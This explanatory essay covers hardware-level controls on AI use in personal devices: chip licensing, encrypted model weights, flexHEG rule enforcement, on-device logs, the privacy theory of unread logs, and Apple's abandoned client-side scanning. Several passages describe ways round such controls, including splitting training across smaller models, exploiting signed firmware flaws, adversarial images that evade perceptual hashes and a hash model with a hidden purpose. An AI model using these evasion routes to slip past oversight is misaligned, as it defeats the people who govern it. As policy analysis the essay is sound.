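The episode shows that a company can build selective refusal into consumer hardware. Nvidia's two announcements describe a driver that detects mining and slows it. They mention no log or message to the company. But mining was unusually easy to detect, because every Ethereum miner ran the same published algorithm, which looks nothing like a game. Forbidden and permitted uses of an AI model can be the same computation. Petrie expected offline licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

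Slowing the card by half was also enough for Nvidia's purpose, since it halved what a miner could earn. It would do much less to stop someone who wants a model to write malware, because they could wait twice as long. Nvidia also needed the limiter to work only while miners were competing with gamers for cards, but a safety rule that failed after 14 months would stay broken on every machine already sold unless the manufacturer could repair it.

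### Weights that run only on approved chips

A developer can restrict the model instead of the machine by distributing it only in encrypted form. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. Each approved chip contains a private key that the chip's owner cannot read. The developer encrypts the weights so that only that key can decrypt them, and the chip does this inside a protected enclosure. The chip then runs the model only with the safeguards the developer requires, such as a filter on the model's answers, and never releases the weights in readable form.

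The chip has to identify which model it is running and check that the safeguards are in place. Some safeguards also require it to examine the prompts. The chip's manufacturer has to vouch that a key belongs to a genuine chip, and someone has to decide which chips receive the model. In a version that Al Ramiah and colleagues call model locking, an oversight body makes that decision, and a laboratory can train and test a model but cannot release it without the body's key.

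This could combine some advantages of open and closed models. Users could run a powerful model without sending their questions to the developer, and the developer would not have to trust them with the weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could also make access irrevocable, which would rule out a shutdown like Anthropic's in June 2026.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that model locking would take one to five years of research. It would build on confidential computing, hardware features that keep data encrypted while a chip processes it. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Nvidia's data-centre chips offered this only for models running on a single chip, and that the company had suggested the next generation would support models running across several chips.

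Encrypting weights does not affect models that are already public. Someone who has downloaded one has an ordinary readable file and can ignore the locked version. To stop that person, the laptop would have to refuse all unlocked models, which would be an allowlist again, with the same consequences for programming. Encryption is more promising for unpublished models, if their developers choose to lock them or a government can make them.

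### Rules inside a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), that could enforce most of these restrictions at once. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a smaller "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and everything outside and has access to all the data and instructions that go in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and can also destroy the chip.

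The owner can use this hardware purely to prove facts to other people, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. In the rules mode, the guarantee processor also blocks any operation that would break a set of rules. The manufacturer normally installs the first rules at the factory. Depending on the configuration, the authority to change them later could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the rule-setter gains great power over how people use the devices, at very little cost.

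A limit on training shows how the rules would work across many chips. Each guarantee processor attaches a "receipt" to its results, stating how many operations went into them. Suppose that three chips have contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, that the next step needs another N, and that the limit is L. The processor allows the step only if:

X + Y + Z + N ≤ L

The receipts have to stay with the model for as long as anyone might train it further. This makes them a lasting record of past computation, so this rule involves monitoring as well as restriction.

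Rules can also require safety tests at intervals during training, and stop the training if the developer skips a test or the model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. But a chip can monitor only its own part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues explain that a developer could get around a limit on model size by training several smaller models and combining them, although this would probably work less well than one large model.

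They make two admissions that matter a great deal for personal devices. One is that a chip cannot detect intent. Using a model to search a program for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. The filters on hosted models had this problem when they blocked Hugging Face from analysing the attack on its own systems. A device can enforce a rule against running a certain model or exceeding a certain amount of computation, because it can check both, but it cannot enforce a rule against attacking other people's computers unless the attack involves a recognisably different computation from the defence.

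Petrie and colleagues also concede in a footnote that restricting small-scale computation is "practically always largely futile", because bad actors can almost always find some unrestricted hardware. They propose that even a chip with an expired licence should keep working if it can confirm that it belongs to a small enough cluster. A single laptop would presumably qualify, so their design would not restrict the kind of machine that most people own.

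This argument concerns people who are determined to do harm and will look for another machine. It is weaker for casual users who ask a model for something forbidden on impulse and give up when the laptop refuses. It would also be somewhat weaker if every new device had the restriction and the old ones gradually wore out, but a laptop bought in 2026 that can hold a 120-billion-parameter model may keep running it for many years.

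FlexHEGs do not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but expect that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years, and that early versions may have to use weaker protection and simpler rules.

### Keeping a rule current

A list of models goes out of date whenever someone publishes a new model. Limits on computation stay current for longer, but Al Ramiah and colleagues note that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit will let through increasingly capable models. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limits regularly. Software flaws are another reason for updates. Petrie warns that if a manufacturer signs a firmware version with a security flaw, owners who stay on that version can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

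Owners have little reason to install an update that limits what their device can do, so the designs give them a reason. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, Nvidia's revised cards would not work with drivers too old to contain the limiter. Petrie's chips would store the lowest firmware version they accept, and that number could only go up. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs updates regularly, for example every three months.

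Rules that expire cause a problem for a device that is often offline. If the device stops working when its rules expire, a farmer checking a cassava leaf far from any signal may get no diagnosis. If it carries on under the old rules, people can avoid new ones by staying offline. As a compromise, Petrie and colleagues propose a permanent set of basic permissions that still apply when everything else has expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. However, if the basic permissions contain a mistake, nobody can reliably correct it later.

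An update can also add a different kind of rule, such as a requirement to report. David Dalrymple, who came up with the original flexHEG concept, wanted the rules to limit what future rules could contain, so that nobody could add such a requirement. In the 2025 paper, Dalrymple and the other authors concluded that this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define terms like "phoning home" precisely enough for firmware to apply them, and get the definitions almost perfectly right the first time, because the firmware enforcing them could never change.

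### Apple's certificate checks

Even without such a requirement, checking for updates can reveal what people do on their machines. Many Mac users learned this on November 12, 2020, when Apple released a new version of its operating system and programs on their computers stopped opening.

Before opening a program, a Mac would check with one of Apple's servers that the developer's certificate was still valid. A certificate is Apple's confirmation that a signing key belongs to a particular developer. According to CryptoHack, a website about cryptography, the Mac needs current information because if a criminal steals a developer's key, Apple has to be able to cancel the certificate at once, before it expires. If a Mac could not reach the server, it skipped the check and opened the program. That day the Macs could reach the server, but it responded so slowly that they kept waiting.

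On the same day, Paul (2020) wrote in *Your Computer Isn't Yours* that Macs were sending Apple a unique fingerprint of every program each time a person ran it. *Does Apple really log every app you run?* (2020) tested this by capturing the message that a Mac sent when Firefox opened. The message contained the serial number of a certificate that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, also uses for its email program. It therefore identified the developer rather than the program, although identifying a developer with only one program also identifies the program. The test also found a separate check that can send a program's fingerprint over an encrypted connection the first time someone opens it.

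Paul had the details wrong, but there was a real privacy problem. The certificate queries were unencrypted, so an internet provider or anyone else who intercepted them could read them. A Mac stored each answer for only five minutes, so it sent a query almost every time someone opened a program. CryptoHack pointed out that both Apple and outsiders could have used the queries to build a timeline of which developers' software a person was using. Apple had built the check to stop malicious software, but it was also a form of reporting by the comparison of two laptops, because Macs running different developers' programs sent different messages.

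Apple replied within days on a support page, which Daring Fireball's *Apple Addresses Last Week’s OCSP Server Failure and Related Privacy Concerns* (2020) quotes. Apple said it had never combined data from the checks with information about users or their devices, and that the checks had never included a user's Apple ID or the identity of the device. It also said it had stopped logging the internet addresses the checks came from and would delete any it had collected. It promised to introduce an encrypted protocol, better protection against server failures and an opt-out setting for users within a year.

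Apple kept part of that promise. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022) found that by March 2022 Macs were storing answers for 12 hours and sending their queries over encrypted connections, and that the service seemed more reliable. There was still no setting to opt out. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) reported that Apple removed all three promises from the support page in September 2023. The page still includes the assurances about logging and user data. Encryption keeps internet providers from reading the queries, but Apple still receives them, and the Mac developer Jeff Johnson has objected that nobody outside the company can verify what it logs.

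CryptoHack describes how Apple could avoid the queries by sending every Mac the full list of cancelled certificates, which each Mac could then check itself. Web browsers gave up this method when their lists grew too long, but newer techniques can compress such lists, and Apple's would be much shorter than the browsers'. If all Macs downloaded the same list on the same schedule, their traffic would not reveal which programs people opened.

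A list of forbidden or approved AI models could work in the same way. Each fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a list of a million model files would be 32 megabytes, which a phone could easily download overnight. CryptoHack speculates that Apple may have avoided sending devices a list of cancelled certificates because it does not want to reveal which ones it has cancelled. A government might also prefer to keep its list of forbidden models secret, but if devices had to check each model with a server, the server's operator could see which models people were trying to run.

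## How a device can log AI use, and whether an unread log invades privacy

A laptop could log its owner's use of AI as a single number, such as the total computation used, or as a complete copy of every conversation. The number is enough to enforce a cap on computation, but enforcing a rule about what people do with a model requires the conversations.

### From a counter to a transcript

The least revealing log is a running total of operations. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each piece of a word that it reads or writes:

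operations ≈ 2 × parameters × pieces of text

If the counter on a laptop goes up by 14 trillion, the owner may have put 1,000 pieces of text through a 7-billion-parameter model, put 100 pieces through a model ten times as large, or played a game that uses the same circuits. The total alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Frequent readings of several counters reveal more. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and the activity of processors and memory. Those classifiers were used in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people who disguise their work. Ansari also considers today's counters the weakest form of metering against a dishonest owner, because chip makers designed them for debugging and left them accessible through the firmware.

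A log of fingerprints records which model files the laptop ran. Combined with the counter, it shows roughly how much text went through each model. A model's name can itself be sensitive if the model specialises in, say, addiction counselling or erotic fiction. If the owner has altered a file, the log contains only an unfamiliar number for it.

If the log included a few thousand of a model's weights, an inspector could probably tell which published model an altered file came from, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. These samples could also reveal something about the owner, since a model trained on the owner's letters may retain traces of those letters.

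The most revealing log contains the full prompts and answers. Only this log could show whether the AI wrote a wedding speech or malware, though it might still not show what the owner intended. It would need little storage, since 2,000 words a day at six bytes a word come to about 4.4 megabytes a year.

### Snapshots for inspectors

The best-known proposal for logging AI work inside chips concerns data centres. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), Shavit (2023) asked how a government could verify that nobody had trained a large model against agreed rules. While a model trains, each chip holds a portion of its weights in memory. Shavit proposed that the chip's firmware interrupt the work at random moments to save a copy of that portion, because if the times were fixed, the owner could swap in fake weights just before each copy.

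The chip stores only a fingerprint of each snapshot of the model's weights, and the owner keeps the snapshot itself. At one snapshot every ten days, a year of fingerprints takes up little more than a kilobyte. An inspector who later reads the fingerprints can demand the matching weights, and the owner cannot substitute others because their fingerprint would differ. The owner also has to store a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The two sides then check, without exposing trade secrets, that this training would have produced those weights. Shavit leaves parts of this check as open research problems.

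Inspectors would visit only a random sample of chips. For a training run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections simplifies to:

inspections per year = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × r)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the owner's chips that took part, and r is the chance that a participating chip saved a snapshot during the inspection period. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and the inspection period is 30 days, r is about 95%. If a company owns 1,000 chips and uses ten of them to train a model the size of GPT-3, a 90% chance of catching the run takes 243 inspections a year. If a company with 100,000 chips uses about 4,000 of them for a much larger model, the same chance takes 60 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, fewer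 than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

Random inspections are much less likely to catch violations on home computers, because a forbidden training run leaves traces on thousands of chips, while a person who runs a forbidden model at home leaves them on only one. To have a 90% chance of catching that person among 100 million laptop owners, inspectors would have to examine 90 million laptops. Random inspections might still deter people if the penalty were high. The alternative is to have every laptop send in its log.

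Shavit excludes consumer devices from the framework and calls surveillance of people's personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit accepts that, as a result, if someone trains a dangerous model and its weights get out, people can copy them undetected and run them on ordinary graphics cards.

In a reporting version of the proposal, the chip can sign the fingerprint and send it to a server that the inspectors trust, instead of storing it. The chip then stops computing until the server acknowledges the message, so this version blocks as well as reports.

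### Receipts, and proof that something did not happen

The receipts that flexHEG chips attach to their results could also serve as evidence for a regulator. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could combine detailed receipts, which record what data each chip processed and how, into more general ones. A combined receipt can give the total number of operations used to train a model, or show only that the total was below a limit. With the second kind, the regulator learns that the developer complied, but not the size of the training run.

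Receipts can also support a negative claim, through what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. The chips' total capacity over a month is a known quantity, so an auditor can check:

capacity = work covered by receipts + idle time + unexplained remainder

If the remainder is zero and every receipt describes permitted work, the chips cannot have done anything forbidden. A laboratory that runs physical simulations on its chips could use this method to prove that it ran no AI on them that month, without disclosing the simulations.

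To prove that they had not done one thing with a laptop, however, its owners would need it to account for everything else they did with it. The authority might see only a single sentence, but the detailed receipts would have to exist at least until the device combined them. The accounting would also have to be extremely precise. An error of 1% over a 30-day month would leave more than seven hours unexplained, enough for a laptop handling ten pieces of text a second to process over 250,000. Training a frontier model would be much harder to fit into such a gap.

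Combining receipts automatically works only for claims that a chip can check, such as the number of operations. A chip may not be able to check whether a model is "safe". If it can't, an inspector would have to read the detailed receipts, perhaps in a controlled room from which the inspector can take away only what they remember, as Petrie and colleagues suggest.

### When nobody reads the log

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, had collected internet and phone data in bulk. Analysts never looked at most of it. Critics called the collection a massive invasion of privacy, while the NSA's director said that its programmes protected privacy. *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (Macnish, 2018) attributes the disagreement to two different definitions of privacy. These definitions also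 give different answers to whether an unread log on a laptop invades privacy.

On the access view, the argument goes:

1. People lose privacy only when someone else actually obtains personal information about them.
2. Nobody obtains information from a log that stays unread.
3. So an unread log does not reduce anyone's privacy.

On the standard control view, it goes:

1. People have privacy only as long as they can decide who learns personal information about them.
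2. A log that someone else can open takes this decision away from them.
3. So such a log reduces their privacy, whether or not anyone reads it.

Both conclusions follow from their premises, and few people would dispute the second step of either argument. The disagreement is about the definitions.

Macnish defends the access view with a story about a diary. He leaves it in a coffee shop, comes back half an hour later and finds it on a stranger's table. She has kept it shut and made sure that nobody else read it. He had no control over the diary during that time, yet he is relieved and concludes that he has lost no privacy.

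Macnish does not think this excuses the NSA. In another version of the story, the stranger has not read the diary but pretends that she has, and demands £100,000. The writer has still lost no privacy, but this is worse for him than if she had read the diary and done nothing with it. When someone loses control of information, the new holder also decides what to do with it and may profit, while the person it describes bears the risk. If the holder is a state, people may avoid lawful protests because they cannot know what it has read.

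Some philosophers who define privacy as control agree with Macnish that unread data does not diminish privacy. Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, distinguishes two kinds of control. "Leeway" control is the ability to decide whether someone else gets the information. "Source" control means that if anyone else gets the information, it is because the person it concerns let them. An unread log removes leeway control but leaves source control intact, and Menges thinks privacy consists in source control. His view has the advantage of not implying, as Macnish's does, that people lose privacy whenever they confide in a friend.

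*The right to privacy and the deep self* (Menges, 2024) raises another objection to the standard control view. In its example, a housemate secretly scrambles an email in which someone tells friends about being in love. The sender can no longer choose whether the friends find out, so on the standard view the housemate infringes the sender's right to privacy. But nobody has learned anything, and the wrong seems to be of a different kind.

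In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) defend the opposite conclusion about stored data. They write about the right to privacy, which someone can violate even if the victim's secrets stay secret. In their main example, Smith taps Jones's telephone while Jones is on holiday, so there are no calls to hear. They think that Smith has clearly violated Jones's right and that the access view cannot explain why. They agree that the stranger with the diary did nothing wrong, but they think this is because the writer lost control through his own forgetfulness.

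A log that the law forces a laptop to keep resembles the tapped telephone, because the owner did not leave it lying around. However, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also hold that people lose the relevant kind of control only when someone attempts to get the information. On their view, a neighbour who invents a device that sees through walls violates nobody's right to privacy until he aims it at a house. They count storing data in the NSA's database as a violation even if no employee looks at it, but a log that never leaves the laptop, and that nobody has tried to open, might or might not count as one. Mainz has since argued that this version of the control view reduces to the access view.

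Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, suggests a way to narrow the gap. His example is a prisoner in a cell with a hatch that someone else controls. Many people feel that the hatch infringes the prisoner's right to privacy even if nobody opens it. An access theorist can agree by adding that the right also protects against a substantial risk of access. This addition also covers a hacker who removes the protection from private files, even if nobody then opens them. Lundgren offers it as a possible extension of the access view and doesn't insist that anyone adopt it.

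### Three logs compared

The views can be compared on three records that nobody has read yet: a sealed diary held by a stranger, a log that only a court can open, and a log that the laptop's owner can delete at any time.

| | Access (Macnish) | Standard control | Source control (Menges) | Access plus risk (Lundgren) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed diary with a stranger | No loss of privacy | Loss while the stranger has it | No loss | Infringes the right if the stranger was likely to read it |
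| Log that only a court can open | No loss until someone reads it | Loss from the first entry | No loss until someone reads it | Infringes the right if the risk of reading is substantial |
| Log that the owner can delete | No loss | Little or none while deletion works | No loss | Little or no infringement |

Unlike the diary, the court's log is something the owner never chose to write and never gets back. Its risk also changes over time. A legislature may at first let courts open such logs only in murder cases and later add copyright disputes, which would open years-old entries to a new set of people. Under Lundgren's extended version, this could infringe the owner's right before anyone reads the log.

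A log that the owner can delete intrudes least on privacy, whichever view of privacy one takes, but it is nearly useless for enforcement, because a person who has broken the rule will delete it. A government could make deletion an offence, or treat a missing log as evidence of guilt, much as Shavit would treat a data-centre operator's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. The owner could then not delete the log without risking punishment.

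The risks a log creates are a better guide to choosing between designs than the definition of privacy. Macnish and Menges both deny that unread data reduces privacy, but both think collecting it can be wrong, because it exposes people to later reading and can make them behave as if someone were watching. Menges adds that it gives the holder power over them, including through machines that analyse the data without anyone reading it. Whether a device should keep a log therefore depends more on who could open it, and how easily, than on a promise that nobody will read it.

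### What people do when they think someone is watching

Snowden's revelations about surveillance created a natural experiment on whether people really change their behaviour. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined whether readers then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. He chose the topics from a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. According to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), this gave him 48 articles related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", with 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 people to rate them on questions such as whether they would delete their browser history after reading about each one.

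The study fitted one straight line to the monthly views before June 2013 and another to those after it. In a simple form, the model is:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

"After" is 0 before the revelations and 1 from then on, and the last term applies only after them. The number c measures any sudden jump or drop, and d any change in the trend. A gradual decline that had begun earlier would show up in b instead.

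The Signpost puts the immediate drop at over 30%. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts it at nearly 30%. Traffic fell further for the topics the raters considered most sensitive.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The Signpost points out that Penney's data covered only desktop computers at a time when readers were moving to phones, though that shift was gradual, so it explains a declining trend better than a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have mattered more. If it sent readers to articles about terrorism, traffic would have fallen back in the following months anyway. Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia as a whole to rule out a general decline, but that comparison cannot rule out the influence of an event that affected mainly these topics.

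Other studies found weaker effects. One by Marthews and Tucker, on which Penney based his design, found a drop of about 5% in Google searches for sensitive terms. Penney also describes Preibusch's study of Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. People changed their behaviour right after the revelations, but the change "faded quickly". Hermstrüwer and Dickert ran an experiment on a different risk, embarrassing exposure online, and found little evidence of a chilling effect, though people who cared less about exposure may have been more likely to accept it.

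Together, the studies make it likely that some people avoided lawful reading for a time because they thought a government might be collecting records of it, even without knowing that anyone had looked at those records. It is uncertain how far this applies to a log on a laptop, since none of the studies measured reactions to a record that stays on the reader's own machine. A bare total of operations would presumably worry people less than a transcript, as long as they believed the device stored nothing else.

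### Cars, trucks and Recall

Most new cars in the United States already keep a log that others can obtain. An event data recorder in the car saves details such as speed, braking and seat-belt use from the seconds around a crash. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, this data belongs to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the lessee. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent to retrieve it, unless a court or an administrative authority authorises the retrieval. The act also has exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research, but it limits the disclosure of personal information from investigations and research.

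Legal ownership of the data therefore gives drivers some control over whether insurers and mechanics can see it, but not over whether a judge can. Drivers get more protection from how little the recorder stores. It constantly overwrites its readings and normally saves them only when something like a crash triggers it, so a court cannot use it to reconstruct a month of ordinary driving. An AI log could also overwrite itself every few minutes unless something triggered a save, although the device would then need a way to recognise the triggering event.

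Truck drivers have a much more detailed log. Federal rules limit how long they may drive without rest, and for decades drivers recorded their hours on paper, which was easy to falsify. In 2012 Congress told the Department of Transportation to require electronic logging devices. The resulting rule, issued in December 2015, covers most drivers who must keep these records. The device connects to the engine and automatically records the date, time, location, engine hours, miles and the driver's identity. Officers can demand the log at a roadside inspection.

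The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents independent truckers, challenged the rule, partly as an unreasonable search. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the rule in October 2016. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the rule involved a search, and found the search reasonable because trucking is a pervasively regulated industry, in which inspectors may examine businesses without a warrant. The same court had thrown out an earlier version in 2011 because the agency had not considered whether companies would use the devices to harass drivers.

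The reasoning in this ruling fits laptops poorly, though a government that wanted logs in them could cite it. Truckers choose to enter a licensed trade with a long history of inspections, and the device records their work. A detailed AI log could include medical questions and drafts of private letters from people using a computer at home, who have not entered any such trade.

Microsoft's Recall shows how people react to a detailed log on a personal computer when no authority is involved. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a feature of new Windows laptops. It takes frequent pictures of the screen and makes them searchable, so that users can find something they saw weeks ago. Microsoft promised that the pictures would stay on the laptop and that users could delete them or switch the feature off. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then found that Recall stored the text it extracted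 from the screen in an ordinary database, which malicious software could copy. In June, Microsoft made Recall opt-in, added encryption and an identity check, and postponed the release. A general release began in April 2025.

These changes dealt with the risk of theft, but not with the privacy of the other people in a conversation. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal made its Windows app block screenshots by default, because Recall could otherwise keep a copy of messages that the sender had set to disappear. The laptop's owner can delete the log or turn it off, but the sender may not know it exists. A log of AI prompts would raise the same problem whenever someone pasted in a friend's letter and asked a model how to reply.

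## How a device can report to an authority

A log on a laptop reaches an authority only if someone collects it, whereas a reporting device sends information automatically. The hard part of designing such a device is limiting what it sends about people who have done nothing wrong to very little. The most fully worked-out design for a personal device that reports its owner is a system that Apple announced in August 2021 but never launched. iPhones would have helped identify people who stored known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The system had nothing to do with controlling AI models.

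Many companies already search for such images on their own servers. They compare uploads with lists from groups such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that may lawfully keep copies of the images. This doesn't work with end-to-end encryption, because only the sender and the recipient can read the messages. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examines client-side scanning, a proposed way around this in which software on the user's device checks content before encryption or after decryption.

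### Apple's safety vouchers

An ordinary fingerprint of a picture changes if someone resizes the picture. Apple instead used a perceptual hash, a short number designed to stay the same after small changes. Its *CSAM Detection Technical Summary* (2021) describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Apple encrypts the list of hashes with a secret that stays on its servers, and puts the same encrypted list on every phone.
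2. When someone uploads a photo to iCloud, the phone computes its hash and creates a "safety voucher", an encrypted package containing the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo. The phone cannot tell whether the photo is on the list.
3. Apple's server can remove the voucher's outer layer of encryption only if the photo matches.
4. An inner layer needs a key that is unique to the account. Each matching voucher contains one share of this key, and the server can rebuild the key only after about 30 matches.
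5. The server then checks the low-resolution copies with a different perceptual hash, in case someone has doctored harmless pictures to fool the first one.
6. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC, which can alert the police.

A designer can split the key using simple geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. Similarly, the designer can choose a curve that takes 30 points to determine, hide the key where the curve crosses an axis, and put one point in each voucher. Someone with only 29 points learns nothing about the key.

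Phones would also have occasionally sent dummy vouchers that looked like matches. Apple would therefore have seen a few apparent matches even from innocent accounts, and could not have worked out how many real matches an account below the threshold had.

The phone wouldn't have known the result of the check, so it would have uploaded a matching photo like any other, and the system would have reported without restricting anything. Because the voucher travelled with the photo, an owner couldn't have used iCloud Photos and withheld the vouchers, but could have avoided the scan by not using iCloud Photos. A person who runs an AI model offline isn't uploading anything, so a designer would have to attach the report to something else that the owner wants. One candidate is the operating licence that some chips would need to renew.

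### What the threshold does

Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) reported three false matches in a test on 100 million photos. To be cautious, Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million. A person with a million photos would then have:

expected false matches = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

The chance of at least one false match would be about 63%, so a system that reported every match would be useless. But if the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches is below one in 10³². Apple's stated target was to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year.

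Real errors are not fully independent. If one of 40 nearly identical sunset photos falsely matches, the other 39 could too. Apple included the second hash and the human reviewer partly to catch such cases. The threshold also weakens enforcement, since Apple would never have learned about a person who stored 20 listed images.

### Why Apple dropped the plan

More than 90 civil society groups quickly asked Apple to abandon the plan, along with the nudity warnings for children that it had announced at the same time. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of the hash function from existing iPhone software and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that its second check would catch such pictures.

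In September 2021 Apple postponed the launch to collect advice and make improvements. In December 2022 it told *Wired* that it would not go ahead. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) lists this decision under the heading "Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning". Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in a letter to a campaign group in August 2023, giving much the same reasons that Apple's critics had given two years earlier. He wrote that scanning everyone's private files would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to searching for others.

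### The case against scanning, and the replies

Abelson and colleagues, fourteen security researchers and cryptographers, made the most detailed case against the whole approach. They call client-side scanning bulk interception, "albeit automated and distributed", because it examines everyone's content to find a few people's crimes. They think it could be more invasive than weakening encryption, since it can search files a person has never sent to anyone. Antivirus software also scans files, but to protect the user.

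Abelson and colleagues also argue that only a policy decision limits the list to abuse images, and that a software update would be enough to extend the scan beyond pictures. Courts might next order phones to block intimate images posted without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to add their own material. Users could not easily notice the change, because phone operating systems are opaque and nobody can publish the images behind the hashes. Criminals, hostile states or abusive partners could also exploit the scanner. Abelson and colleagues found no design that would substantially help the police without unduly endangering law-abiding people. The journal version of *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) adds that Apple appeared to have withdrawn the most ambitious parts of its system.

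Apple answered several of these points. It would accept a hash only if at least two child safety organisations in different countries had submitted it, so no single government could add an image. Every phone would get the same list of hashes, which would make it harder to target one person, and outside auditors could check that the list was the right one. Human reviewers would notice if flagged pictures showed something other than abuse. Apple also promised to refuse any government that asked it to search for other things.

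Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, who then worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its cybersecurity arm, went further in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, and criticised the habit of treating every design as equally dangerous. Anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that compiles such lists, wrote in 2025 that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy.

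Some of the problems have partial technical solutions. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed cryptographic proofs that a list has been approved by named outside groups and does not include a particular lawful picture. Their system can also guarantee that people eventually learn about false matches. Kulshrestha and Mayer had built a scanning system before Apple announced its own, and had warned in 2021 that governments could repurpose theirs.

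These proofs make it much harder to change a list secretly. They don't help if a legislature openly orders a company to add new material, and a company's promise to refuse is less reliable once refusing is illegal. The defenders argue convincingly that Apple's system would have revealed little on its first day, but Abelson and colleagues are convincing that little would have prevented later changes.

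Determined offenders could also evade the scan. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye altered pictures so slightly that a person would still see the same picture, yet more than 99.9% of them escaped detection by common perceptual hashes.

### A matching system with a second purpose

Most safeguards concentrate on the list, but the program that computes the hashes could also have a hidden purpose. Jain, Crețu, Cully and de Montjoye (2023) tested this in *Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose*. They trained a neural network to recognise copies of known images, which was its official purpose. They also trained it to covertly recognise one chosen person's face, by giving new photos of that person a hash close to that of an image on the list.

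The network identified the target 67% of the time and detected copies as well as a network without the hidden function. It could not recognise faces in general, so a test with other people's faces would not have exposed that function. Adding one illegal-looking image to the list was enough to switch on the search for the target.

An auditor who examined every image on the list would find nothing wrong with it. The attacker must control the hashing program, so in Apple's case the attacker would have had to be Apple or someone able to coerce or infiltrate it. Apple's threshold and human reviewers would also have made the attack harder, because a reviewer would have seen holiday photos instead of abuse. But anyone who can replace the hashing program may also be able to bypass the reviewers.

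The risk is probably greater for a device that judges prompts to an AI model. Its classifier would also be a neural network, and no list of known images would limit what it could detect. Its makers could train it to flag malware and secretly train it to flag drafts that mention a certain politician.

### Two thousand false alarms a day

Suppose that laptops across a country make 2 billion checks a day. They wrongly flag one permitted activity in a million. There are 200 real violations a day, and the laptops catch 90% of them. Then:

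false alarms = 2,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2,000

true alarms = 200 × 0.9 = 180

share of alarms that are right = 180 ÷ (180 + 2,000) ≈ 8%

Violations occur in only one of every 10 million checks, so even with an error rate of one in a million, most alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be right, the laptops could make only one error in about 11 million checks.

If the laptops only restrict, these errors cause 2,000 wrongful refusals a day. Most of the people affected will reword the request or give up, though some refusals do real harm, such as when a defender can't analyse an attack in time. If the laptops report, the same errors become 2,000 wrongful accusations a day, or 730,000 a year. Human reviewers could dismiss most of them, but they would have to look at something private from 2,000 innocent people every day.

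Such accusations already happen with server-side scanning. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and Google closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that of 4,192 reports the Irish police received from NCMEC in 2020, 852 contained abuse material. Only 471 of the other 3,340 were clear false positives, so a report can be useless to the police even when the software has not made a mistake.

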